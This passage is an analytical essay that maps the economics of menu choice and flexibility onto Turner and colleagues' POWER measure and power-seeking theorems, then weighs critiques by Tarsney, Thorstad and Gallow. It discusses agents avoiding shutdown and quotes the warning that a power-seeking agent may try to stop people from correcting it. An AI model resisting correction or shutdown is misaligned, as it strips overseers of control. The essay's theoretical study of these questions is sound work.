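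Suppose a dieter has a sensible taste state, in which salad is worth 3 and cake 1, and a greedy one, in which salad is worth 0 and cake 1. The sensible state has a weight of 1 and the greedy state a weight of −1. The menu {salad} is then worth 3 − 0 = 3, {salad, cake} is worth 3 − 1 = 2, and {cake} is worth 1 − 1 = 0. She wants the restaurant to leave cake off the menu, although she prefers a menu with both to one with only cake.

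A second temptation can have its own negative state. If crisps tempt her as much as cake does, but in a different mood, then {salad, crisps} is also worth 2, but {salad, cake, crisps} is worth 3 − 1 − 1 = 1, less than either shorter menu. Dekel and colleagues use a similar case, with sweet and salty snacks, to explain why they allow several negative states.

Without lotteries, we couldn't tell which states count against a menu. Dekel and colleagues give an example in which two lists fit the same ranking, but the same taste has a positive weight in one and a negative weight in the other. With lotteries and independence, the ranking determines the sign of each weight. A preference for flexibility is then the special case in which no weight is negative.

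### How likely a taste is, and how strong

Even with lotteries, choices between menus do not reveal how likely the person thinks each taste is. If we write the probabilities separately, the value of a menu is

V(A) = Σₛ p(s) × max U(b, s),

where p(s) is the probability of taste state s. The ranking of menus depends only on the products p(s) × U(b, s). If we halve the probability of a state relative to the others and double all its utilities, nothing changes.

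Take a diner with two possible moods. Steak is worth nothing to her in a salad mood, and salad is worth nothing to her in a steak mood. Here are two descriptions of her:

| | Chance of steak mood | Steak's worth in it | Chance of salad mood | Salad's worth in it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare craving | 0.9 | 1 | 0.1 | 9 |
| Even chances | 0.5 | 1.8 | 0.5 | 1.8 |

In both descriptions, each mood contributes 0.9 to the value of a menu that offers its dish, so {steak} and {salad} are worth 0.9 each and {steak, salad} is worth 1.8. Also in both, a lottery that gives steak with probability q and salad otherwise contributes 0.9q through the steak mood and 0.9(1 − q) through the salad mood. The two diners would therefore make the same choices whatever menus of dishes or lotteries they were offered.

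The same problem affects the hall with two corridors. If a person goes right, towards rooms B, C and D, we can't conclude that she expects to like one of them best. She may think she will probably like room A best, but only slightly, and that if she turns out to like B best, she will strongly prefer it.

In the usual theory of choice under uncertainty, economists avoid this problem by assuming that a prize is worth the same whatever happens. They can then infer how likely a person thinks an event is from how much she will bet on it. In a theory of changing tastes, they can't assume this of every option, because flexibility has value only if the worth of the options varies.

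Dekel and colleagues suggest, however, that it can assume this of money. They suppose that a diner doesn't know what she will want to eat but does know how much she will value a dollar. Suppose a dollar is always worth 1 to her, and we offer to add salad at $5 to a menu of free steak. With the rare craving, she buys the salad in one case out of ten and comes out 9 − 5 = 4 ahead, so the addition is worth 0.4. With even chances, salad is never worth more than 1.8 to her, so she never buys it and the addition is worth nothing. They only sketched this approach and left the conditions for it to future work.

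Publicly observable events can also help. In the model of *Contingent preference for flexibility* (2013), the menu a person gets may depend on such an event, for instance the weather, which can change how likely each taste is but not how strong it is. Suppose having salad on the menu is worth three times as much to the diner on a hot day as on a cold day, and having steak is worth half as much. Since the strength of each taste doesn't change with the weather, the salad mood must be three times as likely on hot days and the steak mood half as likely. The only probabilities that fit are a 20 per cent chance of a salad mood on cold days and 60 per cent on hot days.

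This works only if the weather affects the diner's tastes. If the chance of each mood were the same whatever the weather, we again could not work out the probabilities from the diner's choices. *Contingent preference for flexibility* gives an exact condition on choices under which the probabilities are unique, taking as given how likely each kind of weather is.

### Comparing menus with later orders

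A more direct way is to watch what the diner orders. Ahn and Sarver (2013), in *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice*, combine a person's ranking of menus with how often she later chooses each item from them. If she orders steak nine times out of ten from {steak, salad}, the chance of a steak mood is 0.9. We can't tell from the frequencies alone how strong her tastes are. But we know from her choices between menus that each mood contributes the same amount to the menu's value, so salad must be worth nine times as much to her in a salad mood as steak is in a steak mood.

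Two conditions connect the ranking with the later choices:

- If adding an option makes a menu better, the person sometimes chooses that option from the enlarged menu.
- If she sometimes chooses an added option, and not just to break a tie, then adding it makes the menu better.

Ahn and Sarver need the exception for ties because a diner offered two identical steaks may toss a coin between them, yet lose nothing if one is removed. To exclude such cases, they check whether she still sometimes chooses the added option after small changes to it and to the rest of the menu. They prove that both conditions hold exactly when the same taste states, probabilities and utilities explain the ranking of menus and the later choices. The probabilities and the relative strengths of the tastes are then unique.

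A diner who sees no point in having fish on the menu, but sometimes orders it when it is there, breaks the second condition because she has overlooked one of her own tastes. Ahn and Sarver show that if only the first condition holds, a person's later choices reveal taste states that she did not foresee. A diner who wants fish on the menu but never orders it seems to value having a choice for its own sake. The first condition excludes this, so in their model options are valuable only because the person might use them.

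Ahn and Sarver note that this kind of test would need a great deal of data. They add that a diner who discovers an unforeseen taste will probably consider it the next time she ranks menus, so her ranking may not stay the same long enough to study.

The probabilities also depend on the assumption that the diner correctly predicts how often she will be in each mood, which the two conditions do not test. Suppose she believes that she will be in a salad mood half the time, and that each dish would be worth 1.8 to her in its mood, but she is actually in a salad mood one time in ten. She satisfies both conditions, because she values having both dishes on the menu and sometimes orders each of them. But the method takes the probabilities from her orders, so it describes her as someone who correctly expects to want salad rarely and to value it at 9 when she does. Ahn and Sarver consider observed choices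 a better benchmark than the usual assumption that prizes have the same worth whatever happens. Observed choices are a good benchmark for a person who predicts her own tastes accurately, but they hide the mistakes of a person who knows which tastes she might have and misjudges how often she will have them.

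## Is POWER the value of a menu, and for whom?

POWER has the same formula as the value of a menu in the work of Kreps and of Dekel and colleagues when we describe each of the agent's options as a lottery and each state as a menu of lotteries.

### From visits to lotteries

Suppose the agent in the hall has γ = 0.9 and plans to go right and take room B. POWER leaves out its present visit to the hall, so the agent makes 0.9 discounted visits to the right corridor and 8.1 to room B. Dividing these by their total of 9 gives a lottery with a 10 per cent chance of the corridor and a 90 per cent chance of room B.

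The lottery gives the chance of finding the agent in each state if we check on it at one random future step, where each step is γ times as likely to be picked as the one before it.

We can do the same with any visit distribution f from any state s. The rescaled version is

g = (1 − γ)/γ × [f(γ) − e(s)],

where e(s) stands for a single visit to s. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, his doctoral dissertation, proves that a visit distribution has no negative entries. The entries add up to 1/(1 − γ), so taking away the present visit leaves γ/(1 − γ), and the factor in front turns this into 1. So g is always a lottery over states.

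Each state s therefore has a menu of lotteries, M(s), with one lottery for each visit distribution in F(s). The left corridor's menu contains only the lottery that gives room A for certain. The right corridor's menu contains B for certain, C for certain and D for certain.

We need lotteries even when nothing in the environment is random. In Turner and colleagues' eight-state example with γ = 0.9, an agent that starts at L1 and alternates between L1 and L2 gets L2 with probability about 0.53 and L1 with probability about 0.47. No lottery on the menu at L1 gives L2 for certain.

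### The two formulas

A reward function assigns each state a number and each lottery over states the probability-weighted average of those numbers. It therefore ranks lotteries by expected utility, as Dekel and colleagues require of a taste state.

Suppose there are finitely many possible reward functions, and write p(i) for the probability of reward function i and U(g, i) for the average reward it gives to lottery g. The best reward per visit that the agent can get under reward function i, from the next step on, is the highest U(g, i) on the menu M(s). POWER averages this over the reward functions:

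POWER(s, γ) = Σᵢ p(i) × max U(g, i), where the maximum is over the lotteries g in M(s).

This is the formula for the value of a menu, with the probabilities of the reward functions as positive weights. If there are infinitely many reward functions, as when rewards are uniformly distributed, an integral replaces the sum.

| Power-seeking theorems | Economics of menus |
|---|---|
| Rescaled visit distribution | Lottery |
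| State the agent is in | Menu of lotteries |
| Reward function | Taste state |
| Distribution over reward functions | Probabilities of the taste states |
| POWER | Value of the menu |
| Optimality probability of an option | How often the person chooses it |

Raising the discount factor γ makes an agent more patient, which changes its menu but not its tastes. Going from 0.9 to 0.99 cuts the chance of the corridor from 10 per cent to 1 per cent and leaves every reward function unchanged.

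A distribution of reward functions can also contain the same taste twice. Doubling every reward doesn't change which lotteries an agent prefers, so a reward function R and its double 2R are one taste state. If R has probability 0.1 and 2R has probability 0.2, together they count as much as R with a weight of 0.1 + 2 × 0.2 = 0.5. A reward function that gives every state the same reward adds the same amount to the value of every menu, so we can drop it.

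The translation also covers actions with random outcomes. Suppose an action leads to state s with probability λ and to state s′ otherwise, and the agent picks its option after it arrives. The agent can then bring about any lottery that mixes one item from M(s) and one from M(s′) with these probabilities. The value of this menu of lotteries is λ times the value of M(s) plus (1 − λ) times the value of M(s′). Turner and colleagues define the POWER that an action seeks as this same average.

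Nobody seems to have published this translation before, though it follows from the two sets of definitions alone. The closest link to Kreps is in a neighbouring field, where *Multi-objective stochastic linear programming with recourse and flexible decision making* (2024) treats a two-stage optimization problem as a choice of menu followed by a choice from it. In its example, a newsvendor who might change her mind about what she wants keeps more flexibility for the second stage by buying 100 copies each of two publications than by buying 100 copies of only one.

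### What the translation gives for free

If someone locks the door to room D, the right corridor's menu shrinks from {B, C, D} to {B, C}. An agent whose goal favours D must then choose B or C, while an agent with any other goal does as well as before. POWER therefore falls or stays the same, whatever the distribution of reward functions. This is Kreps's first condition, that a menu is at least as good as any menu it contains.

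When one menu contains another, the larger menu has at least as much POWER for every distribution over goals, so we don't need to count how many relabellings of the goals favour it. Proposition 6.6 covers this case, because the larger menu contains a copy of the smaller one with all the labels unchanged, but it establishes the inequality only for most distributions.

A lemma in Turner's dissertation gives this stronger result. It compares the smaller set of options under one distribution with the larger set under a relabelled version of that distribution, so if the relabelling changes nothing, both sets are evaluated under the same distribution. The lemma also holds if we average any increasing function of the best attainable reward instead of the reward itself. For example, the function could equal 1 if the agent can get at least 0.5 per visit and 0 otherwise. The average would then be the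 share of goals for which the agent can get at least 0.5 per visit, and a larger menu still could not score lower than a smaller one it contains.

Whether an extra option strictly raises POWER depends on whether any goal would use it. Suppose the distribution covers every way of giving each state a reward from some fixed interval. Turner proves that any option that is uniquely best for at least one conceivable reward function is then uniquely best for a positive share of the distribution, so adding it strictly raises POWER. Options that are never uniquely best add nothing. Ahn and Sarver's two conditions connect the value of a menu with later choices in the same way.

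The economic theorems also justify POWER in a way that its definition does not. Suppose someone ranks all menus of lotteries over a finite set of states by how well they equip an agent, and never ranks a menu below a smaller one inside it. Suppose her ranking also meets the conditions of the corrected theorem of Dekel and colleagues. Dividing the theorem's positive weights by their total turns them into probabilities, so she ranks menus as POWER does for some distribution of reward functions.

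Someone who ranked menus by counting their options would break these conditions. She would rank {B, C} below the menu that adds a coin toss between B and C, although anyone who ranks lotteries by expected utility likes at least one of the two rooms as much as the toss.

Neither the theorem nor a single environment determines which distribution of reward functions to use. Dekel and colleagues recover a person's tastes from her ranking of every possible menu of lotteries. But an environment with eight states has at most eight menus, and very many distributions rank eight menus in the same order.

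### An agent that learns its goal later

In Kreps's model, a person chooses a menu, learns her taste and then picks an item. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, study an artificial agent in the same position. A human knows the true reward function, while the agent has only a probability distribution over possible reward functions. At some random step the human reveals the whole function. Until then the agent can learn nothing about it, and the agent's actions don't affect when the human reveals it.

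Their examples include an Uber driver with no passenger, who drives to a spot from which he can quickly reach many likely customers, and an empty restaurant that prepares for a range of orders.

Suppose that the agent's plan takes it through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, and that it learns its goal at step t. Write R̄ for the average of the possible reward functions. The agent's expected reward per visit is then

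(1 − γ) × [R̄(s₀) + γR̄(s₁) + … + γᵗR̄(sₜ)] + γᵗ⁺¹ × POWER(sₜ, γ).

The first part is what the agent expects to collect up to the step when it learns its goal. The second part is the POWER of its state at that step, discounted for the delay. If chance affects the agent's path or the timing, we average over the possibilities.

Suppose the agent starts in the hall with γ = 0.9 and wants exactly one of the four rooms, each equally likely. If it learns its goal at step 1, it will already be in a corridor. The hall and the corridors carry no reward, so only the second part counts. The right corridor has a POWER of 3/4 and the left corridor 1/4, so going right is worth 0.81 × 3/4 = 0.6075 and going left 0.2025.

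It matters when the agent learns its goal. If it learns one step later, it is already shut in a room, and both corridors are worth 0.2025. If it never learns its goal, the best it can do is maximize the average reward function R̄. If it learns its goal in the hall before it moves, it goes to its favourite room. So POWER is a guide only for an agent that doesn't know its goal yet and expects to learn it while it still has a choice.

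When the average reward is the same in every state, as it is if each state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution, the first part of the formula is the same for every plan. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli prove that the agent then does best by maximizing the expected discounted POWER of the state in which it will learn its goal. The result also holds for any distribution when γ = 1, because rewards collected before the agent learns its goal no longer count.

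They also consider an agent that has the same chance p of learning its goal at every step. It should behave as if each state had a reward of (1 − p) times the average reward plus p times the average optimal value, with a discount factor of (1 − p)γ. Because the average optimal value counts at every step, the agent always has some reason to be in states that suit many goals.

Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli want agents to keep options open for safety. In one of their test environments, an agent on its way to a target can push a crate into a corner from which nobody can retrieve it. An agent that expects to learn its real goal later has a reason to keep the crate movable. But they warn that an agent seeking its own POWER around people may try to stop those people from correcting it. Their model leaves this out, because the human always succeeds in telling the agent its goal, whatever the agent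 does.

POWER is the value of a menu to an agent that hasn't settled on a goal, if the distribution of reward functions describes what that agent thinks it may want.

### An agent that knows its goal

A known-goal agent has only one taste state, so it values a menu by its best item. An agent that wants only room B gets 1 per visit from the menu {B, C, D}. If someone locks the doors to C and D, it still gets 1, so it would give up nothing to keep those doors open.

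An observer who thinks the agent is equally likely to want any of the four rooms correctly calculates that locking the two doors cuts the corridor's POWER from 3/4 to 1/4. This drop is what someone would lose if she had to use the corridor without yet knowing which room she wanted, not a loss to the agent.

Turner and colleagues allow all the probability to be put on one reward function. If the observer knows the agent's reward function and puts all the probability on it, POWER becomes the agent's own valuation of the menu. For the agent that wants B, the right corridor then has a POWER of 1, with or without the locked doors, and the left corridor has a POWER of 0.

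If an agent knows its goal but an observer doesn't, the observer needs the optimality probability to predict what the agent will do. This probability corresponds to the choice frequencies in Ahn and Sarver's model. The same frequencies could come from one diner whose mood varies or from many diners with fixed tastes. If three quarters of orders are for steak, we can't tell from the orders alone whether each diner sometimes wants something else. Only a diner who might want something else has a reason to pay for a longer menu.

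The two quantities differ when there are ties. For an agent that doesn't care where it ends up, both corridors are optimal, so each has an optimality probability of 1. Ahn and Sarver add a tie-breaking rule so that the frequencies add up to 1. When rewards come from a continuous distribution, as in the uniform case, ties between different options have probability 0 and the two quantities are equal.

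### Three rooms in a row

Turner and colleagues show in an appendix that optimal policies do not seek POWER by definition. In their counterexample, each state's reward is an independent uniform draw between 0 and 1, and γ = 1. The action that leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 has an optimality probability of only 1/3, while the action that leads to a state with a POWER of 2/3 has an optimality probability of 2/3.

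A simple layout gives all four numbers. Three rooms stand in a row, with one-way doors from room 1 to room 2 and from room 2 to room 3. The agent starts outside, can enter at room 1 or room 2, and can stay permanently in any room.

A very patient agent that enters at room 1 can have the best of three rooms, so room 1 has a POWER of 3/4. Entering at room 2 gives it the best of two, so room 2 has a POWER of 2/3. But an agent that knows its favourite is room 2 or room 3 enters at room 2, because going through room 1 only delays it. Each room is the favourite for a third of reward functions, so two thirds of agents that know their goal enter at room 2.

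An agent that learns its goal just after it enters goes to room 1 instead. It expects the same reward from every room, so it chooses the one with higher POWER.

Three goals that each reward only one room show why. The table gives the reward per visit from the moment the agent enters, with γ = 0.99.

| The only room the agent wants | Enter at room 1 | Enter at room 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Room 1 | 1 | 0 |
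| Room 2 | 0.99 | 1 |
| Room 3 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Average | 0.99 | 0.66 |

Entering at room 2 is better for two of the three goals, but by only about 0.01 each. Entering at room 1 is better for the third goal, by 1. Optimality probability counts how many goals each entrance is better for, regardless of the margin. POWER adds up the margins, so the one large gain outweighs the two small losses.

Turner and colleagues describe optimality probability as measuring a kind of median of optimal value, while POWER depends on the mean. Subtracting the second column from the first gives differences of 1, −0.01 and about −0.01 for the three goals, so the median difference is negative and the mean difference is about 0.33.

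The same thing happens with uniform rewards. When room 1 is the best of the three, its reward averages 3/4 and the next best averages 1/2, so an agent that enters at room 2 loses 1/4 on average. This happens for a third of goals, so it lowers the average over all goals by 1/3 × 1/4 = 1/12, the difference between 3/4 and 2/3. For the other goals, the only loss comes from a one-step delay, and it shrinks to zero as γ approaches 1. The delay still determines what agents with those goals do, because Turner and colleagues define the optimal policies at γ = 1 as the limit of the optimal policies as γ approaches 1.

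The conflict does not depend on extreme patience. An agent that knows its goal enters at room 1 only if the reward there is at least as high as the average it could get from room 2 onwards. If rewards are uniformly distributed, that average has a mean of 1/2 + γ/6, so entering at room 1 is optimal for a share of 1/2 − γ/6 of reward functions, which is 35 per cent at γ = 0.9. At that γ, room 1 still has the higher POWER, about 0.74 against 0.67 for room 2.

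This layout also shows why Turner and colleagues allow only relabellings that swap states in pairs. Suppose we rename room 2 as room 1, room 3 as room 2, and room 1 as room 3. Then "enter at 2 and stay" becomes "enter at 1 and stay", and "enter at 2, then go to 3" becomes "enter at 1, then go to 2". Everything the agent can do by entering at room 2 now matches something it can do by entering at room 1. If this counted as a copy, Proposition 6.9 would imply that entering at room 1 is optimal for at least as many goals as entering at room 2.

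That conclusion is false because this renaming cycles goals in groups of three. Wanting room 2 becomes wanting room 1, which becomes wanting room 3, which becomes wanting room 2 again. In each group, a patient agent enters at room 1 for one goal and at room 2 for the other two. The proof of the proposition needs each goal to have a single partner, and only a renaming that swaps goals in pairs guarantees this.

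When Turner repeats the example in his dissertation, he captions it "Power-seeking is not necessarily convergently instrumental." Proving that one state has more POWER than another is therefore not enough to predict that agents will go to the state with more POWER. We need the results about optimality probability to predict that.

### How much each goal counts

POWER also depends on the scale of each reward function, while optimality probability does not. Multiplying all of an agent's rewards by 10 doesn't change which policies are optimal, so a known-goal agent behaves as before.

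In the hall with two corridors, suppose the four goals that each reward a single room have probability 1/4 each. The left corridor then has a POWER of 1/4 and the right corridor 3/4. Multiplying the rewards of the goal for room A by 10 raises the left corridor's POWER to 10/4 = 2.5 and leaves the right corridor's at 0.75. The optimality probability of going right is still 3/4.

If the rewards stay the same but the goal of reaching room A is ten times as likely as each of the others, the probabilities become 10/13 for room A and 1/13 for each of the other rooms. The POWER of the left corridor is then 10/13 and that of the right corridor is 3/13, again a ratio of 10 to 3. But the optimality probability of going right falls to 3/13. POWER and optimality probability together therefore separate how likely a goal is from how much is at stake in it, as Ahn and Sarver do by combining rankings of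 menus with later choices.

For an agent whose goal is unsettled, the scale measures how much it would risk under one possible goal to do well under another. If room A might matter ten times as much to the agent as any other room, it should go left, even if it thinks it will probably want something on the right.

If the distribution describes many different agents, each of which knows its goal, their behaviour doesn't determine how to scale one agent's rewards relative to another's. To average the rewards, the observer has to decide how much a gain for one agent counts against a gain for another. Economists face the same difficulty when they try to add up different people's satisfaction.

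Uniform rewards also settle this question in a particular way, though they may look neutral. An agent whose rewards for rooms 1, 2 and 3 are 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49 counts fully toward the optimality probability of entering at room 1 but adds almost nothing to the difference in POWER. An agent whose rewards are 1, 0 and 0 counts equally toward the optimality probability but adds a hundred times as much to the difference in POWER. Rescaling every goal's rewards to run from 0 to 1 would change the values of POWER but not the optimality probabilities.

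When one menu contains another, multiplying a goal's rewards by a positive number doesn't change their ranking, because the smaller menu still can't be better for that goal.

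## Why should every relabelling of a goal count the same?

Kreps's condition can't rank the right corridor's menu, {B, C, D}, against the left corridor's, {A}, because neither contains the other. Turner and colleagues can compare them because they count every relabelling of a goal equally.

Giving every relabelling equal weight is an extra assumption about goals. The theorems are true without it, since they only count relabellings, but we need it to get from that count to a prediction about what an agent will do.

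### Goals nobody knows

Tarsney defends the assumption as a way to describe ignorance. He considers an agent that moves through a decision tree, a finite diagram of choices and chance events in which every path ends in one of at least three outcomes. The agent maximizes expected utility and picks at random between options that tie. We don't know its utility function, so we assign probabilities to all the functions it might have. Tarsney requires these probabilities to meet three conditions:

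- Symmetry: swapping utilities between outcomes gives a utility function that is exactly as likely as the original.
- Regularity: every region of possible utility functions, however small, has some probability.
- Non-uniformity: the agent has probability zero of liking every outcome equally, because a system that cares about nothing hardly counts as an agent.

He deliberately leaves out stronger conditions, such as independence between the utilities of different outcomes, because ignorance alone wouldn't justify them.

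Tarsney calls an agent with such a utility function a random agent. Each choice takes it to a new position in the tree, and each position offers a menu of lotteries over the final outcomes. A ranking of positions is weakly convergent if, for every set of probabilities that meets the three conditions, a random agent is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked of two positions as the lower. It is strictly convergent if, for every such set, the agent is more likely to choose the higher one, and absolutely convergent if the agent chooses it with probability 1.

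### Four ways to have more power

Tarsney thinks of power as the ability to bring about a wide range of lotteries. He gives four definitions of when one position offers a wider range than another. A lottery lies strictly inside a set if every lottery close enough to it is also in the set.

| Definition | The first position has more power if | Tarsney's claim about how often a random agent prefers it |
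|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | it offers every lottery the second offers, and more | more often than not |
| Interiority | every lottery the second offers lies strictly inside the set that the first offers | always |
| Relabelled inclusion | it offers a relabelled copy of every lottery the second offers, and more | at least as often as not |
| Relabelled interiority | a relabelled copy of every lottery the second offers lies strictly inside the set that the first offers | more often than not |

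Inclusion is Kreps's condition applied to menus of lotteries, and Tarsney's proof doesn't use symmetry. The larger menu can't be worse for any agent, and regularity ensures that some agents strictly prefer it. Free information is an example. An agent that learns something before it acts can still do what it would have done otherwise, so learning never removes a lottery from its menu.

Interiority doesn't need symmetry either. Suppose an agent can give any one of three outcomes a probability of 0.6 and each of the others 0.2. More resources then let it give any one outcome 0.8 and each of the others 0.1. If the agent wants only one outcome, its chance of getting what it wants rises from 0.6 to 0.8. If it is happy with either of two, its chance rises from 0.8 to 0.9. Every agent that isn't indifferent between all three outcomes gains something.

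The hall, however, can never lie strictly inside a menu, because a guaranteed outcome is a corner of the set of all lotteries.

To compare the two corridors, we need relabelled inclusion. If we swap A and B, the menu {A} becomes {B}, which is part of {B, C, D}. Tarsney claims only weak convergence here and gives an example to show why. Going up leads to a lottery that gives outcomes 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Going down offers a choice between the lotteries (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6).

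Swapping outcomes 1 and 2 turns the upper lottery into the first of the lower ones, so going down offers a copy of the upper lottery plus an extra one. Yet agents that prefer outcome 2 to outcome 1 go down, those with the opposite preference go up, and the two preferences are equally likely. The only agents that use the extra lottery would have gone down without it. But in the hall, the extra rooms C and D attract agents that would otherwise choose A, so the share that goes right rises to three quarters.

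### A relabelling that goes round in a circle

Tarsney's two claims about relabelled power are false as he states them, because he allows any relabelling. Turner and colleagues allow only those that swap states in pairs. The example of three rooms in a row showed why they need this restriction, and Tarsney's claims have the same problem.

Suppose lottery X gives outcome 1 with probability 2/3 and outcome 2 with probability 1/3. Lottery Y gives outcome 2 with probability 2/3 and outcome 3 with probability 1/3. We get Y from X by renaming outcome 1 as 2, 2 as 3, and 3 as 1. Tarsney's definition therefore gives the two lotteries equal power, and his proposition implies that a random agent is equally likely to choose either. Here is what they are worth to agents that want only one outcome:

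| The only outcome the agent wants | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome 1 | 2/3 | 0 |
| Outcome 2 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Outcome 3 | 0 | 1/3 |

Two of the three agents choose Y. If we are almost sure that the agent wants only one outcome, but we have no idea which, Tarsney's conditions are met and the agent chooses Y about two thirds of the time. If instead the agent almost certainly dislikes one outcome and is equally happy with the other two, it chooses X about two thirds of the time.

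Relabelled interiority fails in the same way. We can adjust X and Y slightly so that each gives every outcome some probability, then let the agent choose either any lottery very close to X or exactly Y. The option near X has more power by Tarsney's definition, but agents that want only one outcome still mostly choose Y.

Both of his proofs still work if we allow only relabellings that swap outcomes in pairs, so the mistake does little harm to his argument. But it shows that treating outcomes alike is not enough to make two options of the same shape equally attractive. We also need to know something about how an agent's utilities are spread out.

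### Easy to please and hard to please

Tarsney's own impossibility result depends on the same fact. Suppose an agent must choose between two positions. In the first, it can remove any one of three outcomes, leaving the other two equally likely. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 3/5, leaving the other two at 1/5 each.

| | Remove an outcome | Boost an outcome |
|---|---|---|
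| Easy to please: two outcomes are worth 1 and one is worth 0 | 1 | 4/5 |
| Hard to please: one outcome is worth 1 and two are worth 0 | 1/2 | 3/5 |

The easily pleased agent removes the bad outcome, and the hard-to-please agent boosts the good one. Symmetry doesn't determine which type we should expect. A random agent will nearly always remove if we are nearly certain that it is easy to please, and nearly always boost if we are nearly certain that it is hard to please. A complete ranking by power must rank one of the two resulting positions at least as high as the other, so it makes a wrong prediction in one of these cases. Tarsney proves that, with three or more outcomes, no complete ranking by power can predict choices without some knowledge of the agent's goals.

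An agent's choice of position depends on how good it finds the middle outcome. If we set the utility of the worst outcome to 0, the best to 1 and the middle one to m, then removing the worst is worth (1 + m)/2 and boosting the best is worth (3 + m)/5. These are equal when m = 1/3, so an agent prefers to remove an outcome when m is greater than 1/3. If we draw the three utilities independently from a uniform distribution, m is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so two thirds of agents prefer to remove. Other symmetric distributions can give a different fraction.

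Tarsney discusses one natural measure of power, the highest probability an agent can give to a set of outcomes, averaged over all possible sets. An agent that can remove an outcome can give any single outcome a probability of 1/2 and any pair a probability of 1. One that can boost an outcome can give any single outcome 3/5 and any pair 4/5. Over these six sets, the averages are 0.75 for removing and 0.70 for boosting. Being able to remove an outcome gives more power by this measure, but every hard-to-please agent chooses to boost. The measure is equivalent to POWER under one particular belief about goals, that the agent is equally likely to be satisfied by any set of outcomes.

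Turner and colleagues can't rank these positions either. All three relabellings of the easily pleased goal favour removing, and all three relabellings of the hard-to-please goal favour boosting, so neither position is favoured by a majority of relabellings in every orbit.

Tarsney thinks power is still a useful guide when an agent can bring about any outcome with near certainty. Such an agent is in almost the best possible position for any goal, so the shape of its goals hardly matters. He expects instrumental convergence to predict much less about agents in a world like ours, where even the most powerful people have far less control than that.

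### Counting the items on a menu

Tarsney's example only works with lotteries. If every option on two menus is a guaranteed outcome, we can turn the shorter menu into part of the longer one by swapping outcomes in pairs, so symmetry alone is enough to rank all such menus by length.

Economists found a different route to this rule. Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, asked how to rank menus by the freedom they give, without using the chooser's preferences. They imposed three conditions:

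- Any two menus with one item each give equal freedom.
- A menu of two items gives more freedom than a menu with only one of them.
- If we add the same new item to two menus, their ranking doesn't change.

They proved that only ranking menus by number of items meets these conditions. In the hall, the menus {A} and {B} tie. The menu {B, D} beats {B}, so if we add C to both, {B, C, D} beats {B, C}. Since {B, C} beats {B}, which ties with {A}, {B, C, D} beats {A}, and the right corridor beats the left.

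POWER also ranks menus of guaranteed outcomes by length if our beliefs about the agent's goal are symmetric and regular, because menus of the same length then have the same POWER and each extra item increases it. So Pattanaik and Xu's first condition, that all single-item menus rank equally, plays the same role as symmetry in the power-seeking theorems.

Critics pointed out that the rule counts near-duplicates as separate options. Suppose a traveller can go by train, in a red car or in a blue car. Under Pattanaik and Xu's conditions, {train} ties with {blue car}, and adding the red car to both makes {train, red car} tie with {blue car, red car}. But most people would say that someone who can choose between a train and a car has more freedom than someone who can choose only the car's colour. Amartya Sen objected that the rule also ignores quality, since three terrible options count for as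 much as three excellent ones.

Later economists tried to measure how varied a menu is. Martin Weitzman's *On Diversity* (1992) started from how different each item is from the others. Klaus Nehring and Clemens Puppe's *A Theory of Diversity* (2002) gave weights to attributes and valued a set by the total weight of the attributes that at least one of its items has. Suppose that travelling by rail has a weight of 3.5, travelling by car 3, and each colour of car 0.5. Then {train} and {blue car} are both worth 3.5. {blue car, red car} is worth 4, because travelling by car counts only once, and {train, red car} is worth 7.

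We can also read an attribute as one of the all-or-nothing tastes in Nehring's model of flexibility, since someone in a mood to travel by car is satisfied by either car. *Preference for Flexibility and Freedom of Choice in a Savage Framework* gives a theorem that covers both a person who is unsure of her future tastes and one who values freedom for its own sake. Correcting for near-duplicates therefore means giving up equal weights for all relabelled goals. The taste for "either car" has a weight of 3 and the taste for "train or red car" has a weight of 0, although relabelling turns one into the other.

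### Dreamland

Near-duplicates cause the same problem for the power-seeking theorems. Thorstad takes Turner and colleagues' eight-state example and replaces the shutdown state with a network of states he calls Dreamland. An agent in Dreamland can move between any two of its states in one step but can never leave. Each state stands for some harmless internal process, such as counting sheep.

If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do on the left or on the right. Three states are enough if the agent can stay in any of them. Turner and colleagues' result about keeping options open then implies that entering Dreamland is optimal at least as often as going left or right, for most distributions and at every discount factor.

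Suppose we replace room A in the hall, which means "switched off", with 97 rooms where the agent can only count sheep, a different number in each. If all 100 rooms have different values, the left corridor is best for 97 per cent of the possible assignments of values to rooms, up from 25 per cent. If the agent doesn't care how many sheep it counts, the 97 rooms behave like one room, and the share goes back to 25 per cent.

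Thorstad argues that Turner and colleagues face a dilemma. If agents would go to Dreamland, we could easily make them safe by building one. If they would recognise the trick and value all its states alike, we can't infer much from the number of states an agent could reach, and the claim that agents avoid shutdown was based on that inference.

I think the second half of his dilemma is harder to answer, because nothing in the mathematics favours the outside world over Dreamland. An advocate of the theorems could reply that the states outside differ from one another in ways that matter to many goals, while the states in Dreamland do not. That is probably right, but it relies on a judgement about which differences agents care about, and that judgement is not part of the theorems.

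The problem grows as the counts get larger. In a small example, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* raises the guaranteed share of relabellings that favour avoiding shutdown from a half to three quarters. It also suggests that perhaps only one reward function in a million makes it best for Pac-Man to die immediately. A figure like this depends on how many of the game's final states we treat as separate things an agent might want.

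### Desires drawn at random

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, also starts from ignorance but makes different assumptions. He imagines a superintelligent agent whose desires assign a number to each complete way the world could turn out. He assumes that the expected number is the same for every world, and that each world's number is as likely to be a given amount above that expected value as the same amount below it. He also assumes that learning how much the agent likes some worlds tells us nothing about how much it likes the others.

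Gallow proves that, in any single choice between two acts with different expected consequences, such an agent is equally likely to prefer either. In the hall where the porter draws lots for rooms B, C and D, an agent that wants only one room prefers to go right for three of the four possible favourites. An agent that likes every room except one prefers to go left in three of the four cases. Both beliefs about what the agent wants are symmetric in Tarsney's sense, apart from the small adjustments that regularity requires. Gallow's assumptions exclude both beliefs and give each direction a probability of one half.

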